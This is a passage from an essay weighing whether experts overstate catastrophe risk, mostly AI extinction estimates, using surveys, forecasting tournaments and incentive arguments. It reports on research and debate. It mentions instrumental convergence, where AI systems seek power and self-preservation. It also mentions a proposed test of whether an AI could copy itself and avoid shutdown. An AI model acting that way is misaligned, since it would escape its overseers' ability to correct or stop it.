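The claim that readers averted the famines can't excuse Ehrlich's prediction, because he had said that hundreds of millions would starve despite any programme begun after he wrote. Farmers were also planting Green Revolution crops before his book appeared. A forecaster who wants credit for a prevented disaster needs to state in advance how likely it is if people act and how likely it is if they don't.

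### The disasters missing from the list

A list of failed prophecies of doom, like Kuran and Sunstein's choice of cases, suffers from the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, because it leaves out catastrophes that no expert foresaw and reassurances that proved wrong. China's famine of 1959–61, probably the deadliest in history, killed tens of millions of people. Most foreign observers missed or underestimated it at the time, and outsiders learned its full scale only in the 1980s, when China released census data. Because the famine ended seven years before *The Population Bomb* appeared, a history of famine forecasts that starts with Ehrlich's leaves it out and makes experts look far more prone to false alarms than one that starts ten years earlier.

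The American space shuttle is a smaller case where people stated probabilities and the final number of losses is known. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, found that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million on the managers' figure and 39% on the engineers' figure. Yet the first 24 flights all returned safely, which had a 79% chance of happening even if the engineers were right. A forecast that understates the risk of a rare disaster by a factor of a thousand can therefore seem accurate for years.

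### What a fair test would need

To test whether experts exaggerate catastrophe, researchers would have to choose the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. For example, they could take every forecast about food supply, optimistic or pessimistic, in a set of journals and official reports from the 1960s. These would include forecasts by the agricultural experts, many of them in the US Department of Agriculture, who according to Ehrlich had moved from pessimism to "limited optimism" after the good harvest of 1967. Their forecasts would score better than his. The same exercise for Chinese agriculture in 1958 would probably favour the pessimists.

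Each forecast would need a date and a definition of the event, to prevent later arguments about what counts as starving. It would also need a numerical probability, which old forecasts usually lack. Researchers could ask several readers to turn phrases such as "virtually certain" into numbers without telling them what happened, though readers will disagree about vaguer words. Forecasts about the same event would have to count as roughly one test, however many people made them.

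Hausfather and colleagues' study comes closest to this. They selected papers by rules that did not depend on how the projections turned out, and they compared each projection with a reassuring alternative, a forecast of no change in temperature. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than that alternative, the projections averaged 0.69. This method works well for temperature, which changes a little every year and is always measured. A catastrophe usually either happens or doesn't, so the same test would have little data. A complete record could show within a few decades that a forecaster as confident as Ehrlich was overconfident, but it could take centuries to show that an expert who says 3% should be saying 1%.

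## Are expert estimates of AI catastrophe too high?

No one can check the accuracy of an expert's estimate that artificial intelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone. People who think such estimates are too high have therefore mostly questioned the experts' motives, and that argument became front-page news in September 2026.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years training models there and at its rival OpenAI, and he wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He put the chance that AI kills all humans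 within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for AI far more capable than people. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Coxon anticipated one reply and wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the posts two days later, with their view counts. Hubinger's post, which gave a numerical estimate, had about 40 million views. A post by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote that he was worried but did not know his probability of literal extinction, had about half a million. Hubinger's estimate cannot explain the whole difference, because he leads a team and posted three hours earlier.

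### How alarm might pay

Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, argued in reply to Coxon in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, so Coxon's sincerity does not rebut his argument. He reasoned that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle office tasks such as email. He also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history.

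His own research gives the idea less support than one might expect. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and entrepreneurial success, so companies apparently do not emphasize danger when they pay to choose their message. Investors may respond differently from television viewers. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's listing on 19 November was the largest on record, but that shows only that ten weeks of talk about extinction did not frighten buyers away. To learn whether the talk attracted them, someone would have to show two similar groups of investors the same company's accounts, include the warnings for only one group, and ask both what they would pay.

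Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online and invests in AI start-ups, wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (The Batch, October 2024) that fear brings cheap publicity, impresses investors and lets a company present itself as the safe alternative to its rivals. He added that some people could sell compliance services if lawmakers regulated AI. He also said he had seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, get attention and praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. In his view, the wish to stay consistent then kept some of them going.

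Ng named nobody and gave no count, but if he is right, people's estimates should climb as they attract attention, and dated statements can test that. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about it and won a Nobel Prize the next year. In 2023 he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave his range as 10% to 20%, so his estimate had not risen after three years of attention. But he is a single case, he was famous among computer scientists before he began warning about AI, and he calls all such estimates "a wild guess". A proper check would follow many people, including those who gave one estimate and then went quiet. Ng also wrote that any particular person's motives are hard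 to guess and that he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

Ng also accused companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including those who publish models that anyone can download. California's SB-1047, the bill he had in mind when he wrote about compliance services, fits this accusation poorly. It would have covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train, so it would mainly have burdened the largest companies, and OpenAI opposed it. In 2026 Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, Axios reported. A company that warned about AI in order to win regulation would presumably welcome audits, though it might still want rules that bind only its rivals. Researchers could test this by recording whom each bill would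 burden and which companies backed it.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the cynics in October 2026. He argued that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot to raise share prices this way would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first claim he cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The same series of surveys contains better evidence for his point. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, the typical respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance in both 2016 and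 2023. In 2016 OpenAI was a new non-profit and Anthropic did not exist, so their marketing cannot have produced that year's figure. A cascade that began with the public warnings of 2023 cannot have produced it either.

The academics have some incentive to be pessimistic, since a frightening field attracts grants and students. But 72% of them wanted AI safety research to get more priority, even though most of them do not work on it.

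Alexander's evidence does not establish his claim that company staff are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm. He lists people who left companies and then spoke out, but such a list could be long whatever the average employee thinks, because contented employees do not announce that they are staying. The people on it are also less independent than they look. Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano had written an influential safety paper with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. The two no longer share an employer, but they learned many of the same arguments in the same office, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers.

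Leaders' early warnings are well documented. Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence at length in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and in 2017, while working at OpenAI, he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Neither man had a product to sell yet, so neither can have invented the danger for that purpose.

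This does not address a selection effect. Someone who expected AI to stay weak had no reason to start a company in 2015 to build superhuman AI, so the founders came from the minority who thought very powerful AI was possible within their careers. Both the hopes and the fears about AI depend on that belief. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument about predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. In one collection of predictions, researchers who worked on general, human-level AI expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. The page acknowledges that the specialists may have known more.

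Alexander's evidence about money is the hardest for a cynic to explain. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him shares worth 2 million dollars. Alexander guesses that Coxon probably gave up millions too. People seldom give up that much money to repeat something they don't believe. (Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares for a one-point better chance of survival, but he gave up nothing by saying so.) A costly resignation is good evidence that someone believes their forecast, but it is poor evidence that the forecast is accurate, and this applies to Kokotajlo's estimate of about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. The employees who resign are also the most worried ones, so their views are a poor guide to what the rest believe. Resigning can bring publicity too, and Coxon was on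 CNN explaining himself the day after he resigned. That does not mean he left for the fame, and a cynic would still have to explain why he chose such an expensive way to get it.

Alexander's last point, that the plot would be stupid, is plausible, since a company that convinces people its product may kill them gives governments a reason to stop it. But the point applies only to claims of a deliberate plan, and Ng and Serazio describe rewards that could encourage such warnings without one.

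### Philanthropic money

Even if corporate profit does not explain pessimistic forecasts, money from donors could. Much AI risk research outside the companies depends on a few philanthropists close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

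In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that one school of thought dominated the wider field of existential risk. They criticised its loose definitions, its arbitrary categories of risk and its moral views, which few people share, and they called for a more diverse field. Cremer wrote afterwards that they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and that people around them had disagreed about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This is evidence that researchers feared a penalty for dissent, and that fear can keep people quiet even if no funder would penalise them.

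It is weaker evidence that the field's probabilities are too high. Cremer and Kemp did not argue that catastrophe was unlikely, and Kemp later complained, with other colleagues, that climate scientists pay too little attention to the worst outcomes. If people in a field fear contradicting their funders, the field could settle on whatever estimate the funders hold, high or low.

Some funders have offered prizes for arguments that challenge their views on AI risk. The FTX Future Fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI if people built human-level systems by 2070. In September 2022 it offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would move its estimates far enough in either direction. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six essays in a smaller contest in 2023. Most of the winners argued that the danger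 was smaller or further off than worried researchers thought, and one of these based its argument on interest rates.

The funders paid for those essays, so they did not want only alarm. But the largest prize was $50,000, and a safety researcher who concluded that her subject was unimportant would have to replace her salary every year. The funders also chose the judges. Funding sceptics for several years, on the same terms as everyone else, would balance the incentives better than a prize.

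AI Impacts denies that funders bias its surveys. Grace writes that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone in particular, and that much of the money pays respondents, which reduces bias. This is a fair defence of the answers, but it does not cover the choice of questions, which Simon's evidence suggested was the main thing money influenced in population research. AI researchers have been asked in four large surveys whether their work will end humanity, and few other professions have been surveyed this way.

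The donors have conflicting interests. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, fund research into AI's dangers, but they were also among Anthropic's first investors and profit when AI sells.

### Who gains from calm

Axios describes AI companies as under pressure from shareholders, investors and their own managers to build quickly. An executive who says publicly that the product has a 15% chance of killing everyone has to explain why the company is still building it, and a lower figure makes for an easier interview. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers do choose sensible-sounding words for the press, while he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, public estimates from inside the companies are lower than what their staff believe. But he is a single source arguing for a position, as Jonathan Shanklin was when he said that climate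 scientists' best guesses were worse than their report.

Alexander asked whether Amodei's views on AI risk came before his company, and the same test should be applied to experts who are not worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on modern AI, is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth 3 billion dollars. But he dismissed the danger for years before founding it. If Amodei's early warnings show that he didn't invent his fear for profit, the same reasoning applies to LeCun's confidence, although he worked for Meta, which also develops AI, for much of that time.

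Self-interest may distort AI company employees' beliefs about their employer more than their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still works at an AI company needs to believe that the company makes the outcome better. Hubinger's post both warned of the danger and expressed confidence that Anthropic was trying its best. Only the warning was inconvenient for his employer, so readers have more reason to discount his confidence in the company.

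Companies could test for a gap between public and private views by letting outsiders survey their staff anonymously. Anthropic's listing would be a good time to do this, because employees will be able to sell shares they could hardly sell before. If holding shares makes people play down the danger, the estimates of employees who sell most of their shares should rise after the sale, relative to those of colleagues who keep theirs. People might also sell because they had become more worried, so the survey would have to record their opinions well before the sale.

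### What researchers say when asked

Surveys capture more than the views of the most outspoken people, provided that ordinary researchers reply. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The invitation did not mention risk, and 2,778 of about 20,000 recipients answered. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

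O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for a probability of catastrophe is misguided, because it hides the diversity and uncertainty of their views and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risk is. In June and July 2024 they asked researchers an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Most respondents (87%) said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

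The 3% does not refute the 5%, as some people have suggested, because the 5% is a probability of extinction and the 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation, because she sees it every day or thinks preventing extinction is someone else's job. The team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%. Even together the two categories reach only 7%, so existential risk is not what most AI researchers think about first. That doesn't mean they think it negligible, and the team doesn't claim that they do. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers are valuable for showing current perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power.

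People who specialise in existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The question covered every cause, not only AI. One attendee put the probability of extinction below 10% and assigned the rest of their estimate to disempowerment.

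A critic objected that the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of views, recommend memos by the best-known advocates of those views, and then present the poll as what the field's leaders think. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. Nobody disputes that most attendees had already decided that the risk deserved their careers. Their answers about money are harder to explain by simple self-interest. On balance, they slightly favoured spending less on the risk of AI taking over by itself, and only 15% put technical safety research among the three kinds of work that most needed more funds. The spending question confused some of them, so this is only weak evidence.

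In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a fourth group, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The survey asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

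| Group | When asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10% |
| AI researchers (O’Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | Greatest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| Safety leaders at the summit | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25% |
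| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | Chance by 2100 that AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

Hubinger looks unusually pessimistic next to the panel. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert gives only a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance that it will kill everyone within ten years. He may still be right, since he sees systems that most of the panel have not seen. But someone who learned about expert opinion only from the September posts would think experts were more alarmed than they are.

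### What the wording does

Grace's survey asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause extinction, and others for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it. The median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than AI causing extinction by any means. Respondents were assigned a question at random, so the wording must have made the difference, unless the groups happened to differ by chance. Tetlock's experts on Canada made the same mistake when he spelled out scenarios for them. An estimate that doubles when the question names a cause is rough, and it could be wrong even if the experts had no incentive to bias it.

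News reports then blurred the results further. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity". The question also covered futures in which people survive without power over their lives. IFLScience called the 5% the mean prediction, but it was the median. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. For the version with a hundred-year horizon, the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

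"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study counted as catastrophic, for example, a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. A reader who sees "10% chance of AI catastrophe" there and in Hubinger's post might suppose that the experts agree. The Forecasting Research Institute set an even lower bar, asking about at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecasters, who are generalists, gave the higher estimate, which is the opposite of what one would expect if specialists were inflating every danger in their field.

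### What self-selection does

Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to do so. AI Impacts has a good reply, which is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Since the figure stays the same without AI safety enthusiasts, they cannot have produced it. But if people who have barely thought about the question give the same answer as everyone else, expertise has little to do with the 5%. It may be what educated people say when they want to express a small chance that they take seriously. The Metaculus forecasters also overestimated small probabilities, whether or not the timing of their rewards encouraged it.

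The London survey is more exposed to the same problem. The team wrote to 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4%. Its invitations offered no payment, while Grace's team paid many of its respondents $50. Most people invited to either survey did not reply, and nobody knows what they would have said.

Selection could explain most of the gap between conference authors' estimates and safety leaders' estimates. Half of the answers to Grace's hundred-year question were 5% or below, and the mean was 14.4%, so the upper half must have averaged between 24% and 29%. If safety leaders came only from the more worried half of ordinary researchers, and none of them changed their minds after joining, they would give roughly the numbers reported from the summit. Funding and status may still have raised the leaders' estimates, but the gap between the groups is not evidence that they did.

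Selection also affects the other side, the general population of AI researchers. People who think a technology may end humanity have a reason not to build it, so the field has probably lost some of its most worried potential members. The London survey is consistent with this: 9% of its respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in another poll. Neither side's median is a neutral baseline for measuring the other's bias.

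Knowledge might account for the gap instead. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about catastrophe were also least familiar with the arguments for it. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

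Field concludes that better communication should begin with teaching the concepts. His data fit that view, but they fit equally well with the possibility that people who find a danger implausible see no reason to learn its vocabulary. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so lack of knowledge could be used to dismiss either side's views. Field asked participants for their opinions before and after they read short, randomly chosen passages. A larger experiment of that kind, with strong arguments on both sides and a follow-up some months later, could show whether learning the arguments raises estimates.

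### Old answers to a moving question

All of the large surveys of conference authors date from 2024 or before, and they may be out of date. In 2023 the respondents thought AI would probably be able to do 33 of 39 tasks within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, was among the six they thought would take longer. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one, as Axios reported. The respondents' forecast for that task was too slow, and a researcher who expects powerful AI to arrive late has more reason to expect people to be ready for it.

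The expert panel's two scenarios show how much an expert's risk estimate can depend on the pace of progress she expects. The slow scenario describes AI that is only a capable assistant to human workers, which is already out of date for mathematics. Suppose an expert accepts the panel's risk figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 3.6%. If the news persuades her to raise that chance to 70%, her estimate more than doubles to 7.6% without any reward for raising it.

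## Can scored track records correct risk estimates?

An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6% may wait decades for an outcome. But she can also forecast events in the coming year, and anyone can score those forecasts when the year ends. If they prove too pessimistic, readers have a reason to doubt her forecast for 2100 as well. Philip Tetlock scored experts this way for his 2005 book. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock had noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going.

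### Keeping score

To build a track record, forecasters give probabilities for events with clear deadlines, and a scorer records every forecast and compares it with what happened. A fair comparison between two forecasters requires both to answer the same questions. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the same five events for the coming year. The table gives their probabilities, with the Brier penalty for each in brackets.

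| Event | Did it happen? | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large bank fails | Yes | 70% (0.09) | 30% (0.49) |
| A ceasefire collapses | Yes | 60% (0.16) | 40% (0.36) |
| A new flu strain reaches ten countries | No | 30% (0.09) | 10% (0.01) |
| The wheat harvest falls by a tenth | No | 40% (0.16) | 10% (0.01) |
| A major port closes for a week | No | 30% (0.09) | 5% (0.0025) |
| Average penalty | | 0.118 | 0.175 |

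Anna has the better record, although she gave every disaster a higher probability than Ben did. The more pessimistic of two forecasters can also be the more accurate. But five questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. If the ceasefire had held, Ben would have had the better score, 0.135 to Anna's 0.158.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports scores between 0.107 and 0.126 for the combined forecasts of Metaculus users on past questions. Anna's 0.118 falls within that range, but she may be less skilled than the Metaculus crowd if her questions were easier. For example, a forecaster needs little skill to get a nearly perfect score on questions about whether it will rain in a desert.

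Scorers also have to wait until every question's deadline has passed. Suppose a set of questions asks whether particular dams will fail before 2040. Each question closes as soon as its dam fails, but otherwise stays open until 2040. Someone who scores all the closed questions in 2030 will therefore count the dams that failed and leave out those still standing, so the forecasters will seem to have underestimated the risk. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates this problem with 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had deadlines after the researchers collected the data, but including them visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasters appeared.

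A record that counts only hits and misses also misleads by rewarding people who predict what is nearly certain. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok 2026) describes a public database that uses AI to find and mark tens of thousands of predictions by named people. It ranks them by the Wilson score, which lowers a person's success rate by more when it rests on few predictions. In the usual version, 80 correct predictions out of 100 score 0.71, while 9 out of 10 score only 0.60. This stops people from ranking high on a few lucky guesses, but not from ranking high by making only safe predictions. Someone who accurately warned of many 5% dangers would rank very low if the software marked each warning as a prediction. Tabarrok, whom the database ranked first, noticed that the software sometimes treats remarks about current events as predictions.

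Once a record is long enough, a publisher can use it to correct new forecasts. If events that a group of experts rated 30% likely have happened 15% of the time, the publisher can print 15% beside the group's next 30% forecast. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, prints "calibrated" expert forecasts for six events alongside the experts' own median forecasts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

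A track record can correct a new forecast only if the past forecasts resemble it. Researchers led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University checked 1,014,122 forecasts from three prediction markets and Metaculus. According to a summary quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), the forecasts were well calibrated overall. But Blizovsky (2026) reports on the Israeli science site Hayadan that the probabilities were systematically too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. A reader using the overall record would therefore leave a forecast of war unchanged, although it was probably too high. Many questions about war can resolve early only as "yes", so some of the excess may come from the timing of rewards that Hoga and Lehmann studied.

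### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the most ambitious attempt to score forecasts of catastrophe. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate change and 15 in long-run risks in general.

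Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, next in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers paid people for staying to the end, for accuracy, and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so nobody gained by keeping a good argument secret. Nobody could score forecasts about 2100 in time to pay for them, so participants also had to predict the others' forecasts.

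The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. AI specialists put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction caused by nuclear war at 0.55%, compared with 0.074% for superforecasters. The specialists' estimates were seven to eight times as high on both subjects. Hype about AI cannot fully explain the gap, because nuclear specialists had no comparable boom to profit from.

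Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "large-scale disagreement and minimal convergence of beliefs". This is odd if both sides were reasoning well. A doctor who learns that an equally competent colleague has read the same notes and is far less worried about the patient should become a little less worried herself.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when nobody could later embarrass them with the outcome. They point out that participants who were strongly worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be.

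This is the tournament's best evidence that the high estimates are biased, but it also has a possible innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses people should give modest forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. People often overestimate how many others share their views, and the experts had a reason to do so. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

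Participants who discussed the tournament online gave more mundane reasons for the failure to converge. The experts met the superforecasters only after months of work, and posting in the forum was optional. One participant thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss complicated subjects, and another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The groups were also self-selected. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

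### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

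Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that move slowly. A rule that always predicts no disaster will appear accurate until one happens, as the NASA managers' estimate did during the first 24 shuttle flights.

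Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems had achieved by mid-2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
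| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected 4.50 and experts 3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Specialists may therefore expect their own subject to move quickly. That is not the same as alarmist bias, because cheap hydrogen would make climate change less dangerous.

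### What the answers say about bias

The experts' short-range forecasts were no less accurate than the superforecasters', and they were more accurate on AI, where critics most often accuse experts of exaggeration. This is evidence against the idea that experts gave high estimates of extinction because they were worse forecasters or because they exaggerated everything.

The AI results are still weaker evidence than they look, because all four came from one burst of improvement in language models. They are closer to a single piece of evidence, which would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress by between two and four. If they were independent, they would multiply those odds by about 65. The Olympiad question also asked in which year AI would win gold, so it could presumably be scored in 2025 only because AI won early. Without that question, the average probabilities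 are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts.

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the result gives neither critics nor worried experts good evidence that the other side's estimates of extinction come from poor judgment.

The comparison could also have missed a real but modest correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates. If the true correlation were 0.2 and half of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions were due to luck, the observed correlation would average about 0.14. Among 150 people, chance alone often produces correlations that large.

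Even a perfect record on short-range forecasts would not show that an expert's estimate of extinction risk is unbiased. An expert who exaggerates that risk to attract grants gains nothing by exaggerating her forecast of the price of hydrogen, so she could still forecast that price honestly.

One commenter found that three forecasters (two of them groups) with unusually strong results in an annual contest separate from the tournament gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. Three cases chosen after the fact are weak evidence, but the gap between superforecasters and experts may depend partly on which good forecasters an organiser invites.

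### Questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find near-term events that would bring people worried about AI and sceptics closer to agreement. It recruited eleven people from each side, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. It asked them for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that left the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years. The worried group's median was 25% at the start and 20% after eight weeks, while the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate had little to do with even these small changes. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk.

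Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried participants, so their 20% estimate does not represent AI experts in general.

The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. In their example of a useful question, a sceptic whose estimate for 2100 is 1% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates must average 1%, because if she expected her estimate to rise by 2030, she should raise it now. At least half of the people in each group had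 a question about as informative as this one, or more so.

The best question for both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations of danger more than theories, while a no would reassure the other side, since years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Yet the researchers expected the answer to narrow the typical gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They doubt that any single question could do much better, because two sides who agreed on a decisive test would probably already disagree less.

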